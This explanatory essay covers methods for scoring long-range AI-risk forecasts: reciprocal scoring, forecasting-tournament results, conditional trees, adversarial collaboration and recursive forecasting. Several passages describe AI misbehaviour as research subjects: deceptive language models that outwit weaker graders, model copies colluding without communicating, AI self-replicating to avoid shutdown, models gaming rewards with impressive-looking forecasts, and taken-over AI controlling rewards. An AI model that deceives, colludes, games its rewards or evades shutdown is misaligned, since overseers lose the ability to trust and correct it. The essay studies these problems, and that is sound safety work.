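 Suppose people assume that others think as they do. One superforecaster puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.01%, another puts it at 20%, and each predicts that the group's median will match her own number. The median is 0.38%, so the first is off by 0.37 percentage points and the second by 19.62. Their squared errors are about 0.14 and 385. Neither has understood anybody else's arguments, but the first looks like an excellent judge of other people, because there is so little room to be wrong on the low side. (In ratios they did about equally badly: the first was off by a factor of 38 and the second by a factor of 53.)

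Some direct evidence supports this explanation. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. The proponents' own forecasts were also particularly extreme at long range but not at short range. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon.

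Projection may not be the full explanation. If it were, the best predictors should hold views close to the medians they had to predict, which were 0.38% and 3%, but the top fifth of each group was below both. These fifths contained only 16 and five people, though, and differences of a fraction of a percentage point barely affect a squared error, so the pattern could easily be due to chance.

Another possibility, raised by Hadshar, is that superforecasters just know what their friends think. They are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. They had higher reciprocal scores than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Familiarity could explain the gap between the groups, but it doesn't obviously explain why worried superforecasters did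 worse than unworried ones.

Clancy's inference is still some reason to doubt the highest estimates. Someone who wrongly believes that most informed people share her alarm may not have understood their objections, even after months of discussion. The inference is a much weaker reason to prefer 0.1% to 3%, since people who gave either estimate could predict the medians well.

### What happened when 38 questions resolved

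The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, compares the forecasts with reality on the first 38 questions to resolve. Both groups had expected much slower progress in AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
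| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

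The results mildly support using a median in place of the truth. The median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. But there was no evidence that even the median beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

The institute also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on short-run questions and their views about existential risk. This counts somewhat against Clancy's argument. If intersubjective accuracy reflects good general judgment, and good judgment leads to low estimates of risk, then people with good short-run records should have given low estimates too. But the test is weak. Morris, who co-wrote the institute's review of lessons from the tournament, notes that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of the short-run questions, and outcomes can't distinguish between people who made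 the same forecast.

The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress also do not show that their extinction forecasts were far too low. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who replied had given a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100 in the tournament, and they gave 1% on this assumption. The median for the experts who replied rose from 2% to 6%. Assuming faster progress therefore raises the superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold but leaves it well below the experts', so much of the disagreement is about what happens once such AI exists.

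### When a crowd is a better judge than the outcome

The Olympiad question shows how a mistaken panel affects scores. Suppose the panel's median is 2.3%, and two forecasters say 3% and 30%. Their squared distances from the panel are 0.00005 and 0.077, so the first wins, since lower is better. Their scores against the actual outcome are 0.94 and 0.49, so the second wins. The forecaster who said 3% would also have scored better against a panel of the tournament's experts, at 8.6%.

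One surprise doesn't prove that a panel is biased, because events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. The four AI results also all depend on the pace of AI progress, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, from 2021 to 2023, in which experts and superforecasters also systematically underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH.

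There is also good evidence in favor of intersubjective measures. In *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, 894 participants made forecasts and predicted what others would forecast. Intersubjective measures identified skilled forecasters more efficiently than scores against real outcomes did. The paper attributes this to noise in the outcomes, since a crowd's combined forecast can be less noisy.

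For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 50%. The worse forecaster gets the better score whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time. It takes 84 independent questions like this one for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard deviation, and the institute's check had only 38 questions. But if a crowd's median forecast is 65%, comparing both forecasters with that median ranks them correctly on the first question.

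If the crowd's median is 55%, the comparison ranks the two forecasters wrongly. It favours whichever forecaster is closer to the median, so the median has to be above 60%, the midpoint between them, for the ranking to be correct. More generally, when one forecaster is exactly right, the ranking is correct as long as the median errs towards her rival's forecast by less than half the distance between the two. Asking many questions averages out luck in the outcomes, but not a bias that runs in the same direction on every question. The study of 894 people is therefore compatible with the Olympiad example, because peer comparison is efficient as long as the crowd isn't seriously biased on the questions asked.

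An organiser can test for such a bias on questions that resolve, but has to assume that it is small on questions about human extinction. This assumption is harder to believe when the probabilities are low. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that most evidence about how to elicit forecasts comes from questions whose true answers are between 20% and 80%. A commenter on the institute's announcement pointed out that when it surveyed the public about extinction, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates by six orders of magnitude. An employee replied that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

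### AI systems as panel members

An organiser could also put AI systems on the reference panel. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), the forecasting site Metaculus combines the best AI systems from its competitions and tests them against about ten expert forecasters on roughly 100 questions.

AI systems as accurate as the experts might still make a poor panel if they tend to make the same mistakes. Averaging ten forecasts with equally large, independent errors cuts the variance of the error to 10% of a single forecast's. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 55%, and adding more forecasters can't bring it below 50%. Models trained on much of the same text could plausibly have errors that correlated. Reciprocal scoring has a further problem, because it guards against collusion by stopping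 the teams from communicating, and two copies of one model on opposite teams can agree without communicating.

Researchers have also turned these methods on the models themselves. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to evaluate and train language models on questions where no reliable grader is available. Several models answer the same question. Another model, which can be much weaker, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model earns

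log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer).

An answer that raises the estimate from 20% to 40% scores log 2, or about 0.69. The weak model receives a logarithmic score for its own estimates, which rewards honest reporting.

Peer prediction scores an answer by how much it helps a model predict the other answers. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues retrained an 8-billion-parameter model, which earlier training had made deceptive, to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the predicting model had only 0.135 billion parameters. Models used in the more usual way, to grade answers directly, did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. Direct grading requires the judge to detect the deception itself,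 which peer prediction does not.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if all the models share a prior, and that no other equilibrium gives them a higher reward. This improves on the game in Gao and colleagues' experiment, where people earned more by coordinating on false reports. They also prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium without a shared prior if the models are numerous and their priors are drawn independently from the same population.

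In both theorems, an honest model is one that reports its own answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose nearly every model in the pool had learned to treat an Olympiad gold by 2025 as very unlikely. A model that agreed would score close to zero, because the predictor already assigned a high probability to the others giving that answer. A model that had correctly worked out that gold was likely would score below zero if its answer lowered the probability the predictor assigned to the others' answers.

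## Conditional trees and chained forecasts: replacing a distant AI question with nearer ones

Reciprocal scoring and similar methods keep the distant question and use a substitute for its answer. Another approach is to ask about nearer events. If a forecaster would be much more worried about extinction after AI systems did some particular thing by 2030, an organiser can ask whether the systems will do it, and that question can be resolved in 2030.

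*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that the Forecasting Research Institute tried between May 2022 and October 2023. A conditional tree is a simplified Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain events by conditional probabilities. Every tree in this project ended in the same ultimate question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The hard part is choosing the earlier events, which are called indicators or cruxes.

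### From interviews to questions

The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. A typical interview went as follows:

1. The interviewee gives her probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.
2. She brainstorms events that could happen by about 2030, that she considers at least 10% likely, and that would raise this probability a lot.
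3. She picks the best one, or a combination, and says what her probability of extinction would be if it happened.
4. She does the same for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070, to trace a path of increasingly strong warning signs.

Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would receive $1,000. The institute's staff then turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with resolution criteria. One is whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country will shut many people out of ordinary life, for example by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election.

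Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, estimating the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened. The researchers used these estimates to shorten the list, and the same superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven worried experts also rated a few questions each.

### Value of information

A good indicator has to be uncertain, and its answer has to matter. Value of information (VOI) combines the two. If U is extinction and c is the indicator event, then

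VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c) ‖ P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c) ‖ P(U)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no question,

KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is how much expected logarithmic score a forecaster loses by reporting q when the right probability is p. VOI is therefore how much she expects her score on the ultimate question to improve if she learns the indicator's outcome.

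Suppose she gives the indicator a 20% chance, and puts extinction at 3% if it happens and 0.5% if it doesn't. Her overall probability of extinction is 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%. The divergence from 1% to 3% is about 0.0132, and from 1% to 0.5% it is about 0.0015, so

VOI = 0.2 × 0.0132 + 0.8 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.0039.

That number is hard to interpret by itself, and it will be small for anyone who is already nearly sure that extinction won't happen. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide it by the value of being told the answer to the ultimate question, which is the most she could learn. This maximum is the entropy of U, −P(U) ln P(U) − (1 − P(U)) ln(1 − P(U)), or about 0.056 for a probability of 1%. Her indicator's value is about 6.9% of the maximum.

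### How the questions scored

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Nine of the 13 tree questions they rated at length were more informative than all ten. Among questions resolving by 2030, the tree questions were nine times as informative on average (p = .025). Among questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = .10).

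| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual, by 2050 | Tree | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel, housing or the internet, by 2030 | Tree | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Tree | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system that sought power, by 2050 | Tree | 1.59% | 3.00% |
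| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 | Tree | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes the Turing test set by a well-known bet, before 2030 | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |

*Each figure is the group's mean percentage of maximum VOI.*

To build a full tree, the researchers asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four high-scoring questions. Seven replied. Their average probability of extinction would rise from 0.94% to about 10% if all four bad events happened, and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

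The institute posted four of the best questions for the public to forecast, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) pairs each of them with the extinction question. Few people have taken part. In January 2025, the 16 forecasters on *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, a question about AI shutting people out of ordinary life, put the chance at 7.9%. The institute's superforecasters had given an average chance of 16%, and its experts 37%.

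The revenue question, Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double* (2024), was at 40% in November 2025, with 29 forecasters. That looks low given the trend in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, where the leading labs' revenue triples every year. Doubling every two years requires growth of only about 41% a year. But lab revenue is a narrower measure than all revenue from deep learning, and the doubling has to continue until 2030.

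The conditional questions have attracted even less interest. In May 2026 Manifold's *Conditional on the following events* was still open and had only two traders. Its prices implied a 45% chance of extinction if developers shut down a power-seeking AI system by 2050 and 13% if they don't, and a 13% chance if deep learning revenue keeps doubling and 5% if it doesn't. A person could hold all four views only if she were certain that revenue would keep doubling and that the shutdown would never happen, so prices like these are very weak evidence about AI risk.

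### How much the ratings show

The high average for the question about shutting people out of ordinary life comes mostly from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. That scenario therefore accounted for half of this person's total extinction risk, which gives the question 25% of the maximum VOI. The other seven forecasters averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. That is still higher than any platform question, but dropping this one rating would cut the tree questions' average for 2030 by about a third. One person's strong opinion also raised the average for the top question. McCaslin and colleagues reply that an outlier in a small sample may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is possible, but a sample of eight is too small to show how large the faction is.

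The comparison with the platforms is also uneven, because the researchers chose most of the tree questions for doing well in the quick round but chose the platform questions for their popularity. People often follow a question because it is interesting in itself. Two of the popular questions, about AI films and chess-playing language models, scored 0.00%. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a deliberate search for informative questions should be expected to beat platforms that don't select for them.

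They also included two tree questions picked at random from those that had done badly in the quick round. These scored 0.02% and 0.26%, similar to the platform questions. So the advantage may come as much from sorting the questions as from interviewing experts, and a fairer test would sort a few hundred platform questions in the same way.

The one-minute judgments didn't sort the questions reliably, either. The quick round eliminated the question that eventually scored highest, and the researchers added it back later. To stand in for the experts in the filter, they relied on five colleagues who knew the experts' views well, but on the 2030 questions these colleagues' rankings correlated negatively with the experts' actual ratings.

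The comparison also used only superforecasters, who on average put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25%. The experts averaged 17% and valued very different questions. They rated one of the popular platform questions, on whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040, above every tree question for 2030 that they saw. Only four to six experts rated each question, so this is weak evidence, but it is enough to doubt that the ninefold advantage would hold for people who are worried about AI.

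All these figures also depend on conditional forecasts that nobody has scored. The raters received a fixed fee, and many struggled to give coherent answers at first. For example, it is incoherent to put extinction at 1% while giving an event a 20% chance and extinction a 10% chance if that event happens, because that path alone contributes 2%. The survey prompted raters to revise such answers, but coherent answers can still be wrong.

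McCaslin and colleagues present the ratings as a demonstration of the method and warn against relying on them. They also propose that, once the 2030 questions resolve, researchers ask the same people for new forecasts of extinction and check whether the forecasters had changed their minds as they predicted. If the indicator doesn't happen, the forecaster in the worked example should report about 0.5%.

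This would test whether people can predict their own opinions, which is worth knowing, but someone who accurately predicted their own mistaken opinion would pass. Other news will also have moved their forecasts by then. Two of the superforecasters already roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between July 2023 and early 2024, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether events or the exercise of thinking through scenarios caused this.

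### People may need different trees

A ranking of indicators assumes that everyone can usefully divide the problem in the same way. Molly Hickman, who worked on the institute's project, doubts this. She and Agrawal argue in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* that people who disagree often think with different "primitives", the basic concepts from which they build their picture of the world. For example, Arjun may think about how competent institutions are in general, so questions about how governments handle two different crises are nearly redundant for him. Bernice may think the crises have little to do with each other and need both answers. Hickman and Agrawal suggest that each forecast on the other's tree to find out whether they disagree about the probabilities or about which questions matter.

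They also treat incoherence differently. Suppose someone puts extinction at 10%, then considers an indicator and says 13% whether or not it happens. Her forecast is the same either way, but the indicator still earns 1.4% of the maximum under their version of the formula, because her conditional forecasts differ from her original one. They accept this because considering the indicator changed her mind. That is reasonable for someone trying to clarify her own views, but it would be a bad way to choose which events a government should watch.

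The interviews and question-writing made the institute's project expensive, but language models might make it cheaper. At a 2023 conference, Hickman and Agrawal had half of the people in a room write indicator questions. The other half judged these questions, mixed with others from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. The judges found the model's questions more informative on average, though the test was very small.

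### Would the answers settle the argument?

An indicator can be informative to two people without bringing them any closer together. Value of discrimination measures how much less they should expect to disagree once they learn its answer. The researchers define the disagreement between Alice and Bob as what Alice would gain in logarithmic score by adopting Bob's forecast if he is right, together with what Bob would gain by adopting hers if she is right. If D is this disagreement,

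value of discrimination = D(now) − [P(c) × D(if c) + P(not c) × D(if not c)],

where P(c) is a compromise between their two probabilities for the indicator. The result is negative if they should expect the answer to drive them further apart.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about how likely that growth is, so learning whether it happens would remove 99.3% of their disagreement.

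Real disagreements turned out to be very different. In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which covers both extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. By the end they could summarise each other's arguments well, but the sceptics' median forecast had only risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's had fallen from 25% to 20%.

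Participants and staff suggested about 250 indicators. The best one for narrowing the gap was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could replicate itself and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of a sceptic and a worried participant, learning the answer would be expected to cut the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, about 5%.

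The forecasts behind this figure show why it is so small. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance and, if it were made, would put the probability of catastrophe at 1%, while the median worried participant gave 25% for both. Even after the finding that was supposed to bring them together, their forecasts of catastrophe would differ by 24 percentage points.

Part of the reason is that a sceptic who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't coherently give herself more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%, so no indicator can be expected to move her very far. The two groups also disagree about what will happen long after 2030. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Several surprises together might close more of the gap, but the Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask how the indicators were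 correlated, so nobody can simply add up their effects.

The median sceptic found the most informative indicator for 2030 to be whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk, while the median worried participant chose whether respected alignment researchers would change theirs. These questions will resolve, but only on other people's opinions, so the problem of deciding whose opinions to trust returns.

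The collaboration also shows how fragile conditional forecasts can be. Will Aldred, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the trees project, was surprised that experts considered extinction about twice as likely if AI shut people out of ordinary life by 2030, since he thought such a warning might instead frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that few experts had rated the question, and that worried participants in the collaboration expected a series of escalating AI disasters to lower the risk.

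But that result depended on the version of the question. In a round that allowed about ten minutes per question, the worried group's median probability of catastrophe was 37% if the disasters happened and 23% if they didn't. On a more carefully written version, which allowed about an hour, the medians were 17% and 23%, so the disasters now lowered the group's forecast instead of raising it. Either the wording or the extra time could explain the reversal.

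### Recursive forecasting

In April 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Recursive forecasting*, in which Arun proposes rewarding an AI system for predicting its own later forecasts. Arun notes that developers usually reward a model soon after it answers. They can check a two-week forecast against reality, but they have to grade a long-range forecast on how good it looks. A model that pursues only immediate reward will then try to make its long-range forecasts look impressive, even if it could have made them accurate.

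Arun's solution is to break the long forecast into short ones. Suppose that on 7 August 2032 a developer wants a forecast of the US presidential election that November, and that the model will only try hard on questions that resolve within about a month:

- On 7 August the model predicts what it will say on 7 September. The developer rewards it in September according to how close it was.
- On 7 September it predicts the forecast it will make on 7 October, and gets its reward in October.
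- On 7 October it forecasts the election itself, and the result determines its reward in November.

The election result gives the model a reason to be accurate in October, so its best answer in September is its prediction of an accurate October forecast. Suppose that in September it estimates a candidate's chance at 60%, and that the next month's news is equally likely to move this to 50% or 70%. The average of those is 60%, so under squared error its best answer is 60%, which is also its honest forecast of the election. The same reasoning applies to its August forecast.

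This closely resembles temporal difference learning, a standard method that trains a system to make better estimates by adjusting each one towards the next. Arun hopes a capable model would respond to the incentives even before any such training, provided it believes the developer will give the rewards as described.

However, errors can build up along the chain. Suppose the model has an optimistic bias that adds two percentage points to every answer, and it accounts for this bias when predicting its later answers. Its October forecast is two points too high. In September it predicts that forecast and adds two more, so by the same process its August answer is six points too high. Training should correct this, because each answer is two points above the one it predicts and so loses some reward. Arun reports no experiments, so it is unknown how quickly training would correct the bias.

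A forecast can also cause the event it predicts. In Arun's example, several AI companies ask whether their competitors will keep to cautious schedules, and the model predicts that most will speed up. Each company reads this, decides that falling behind is too risky, and speeds up. The model then receives its full reward because the forecast came true, even though the forecast helped to start the race.

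The method depends most on scoring the last step against a real outcome. Otherwise, the model could forecast 50% every month and always predict its next forecast correctly, which is the lazy equilibrium from reciprocal scoring again. A question about AI takeover has this problem even though it has a true answer. If AI systems take over before the last reward is due, they may control that reward, so the last model in the chain would maximize its reward by giving the answer it expects them to reward. Each earlier model would then maximize its own by predicting that answer. If a takeover means that nobody hands out rewards, the model would do best by putting the chance of a takeover at zero, like the forecaster at the firm that might go bankrupt.

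Arun suggests ending the chain at an earlier warning sign that developers can measure, such as the first failures of their controls on their own AI systems. The sign would have to appear well before any takeover, since otherwise the AI systems that took over could still reward or punish the last forecaster. Developers might then get an honest forecast of the warning sign. But to learn the chance of a takeover, they would also need to know how likely one is after the sign appears, which is another conditional forecast that nobody can score.
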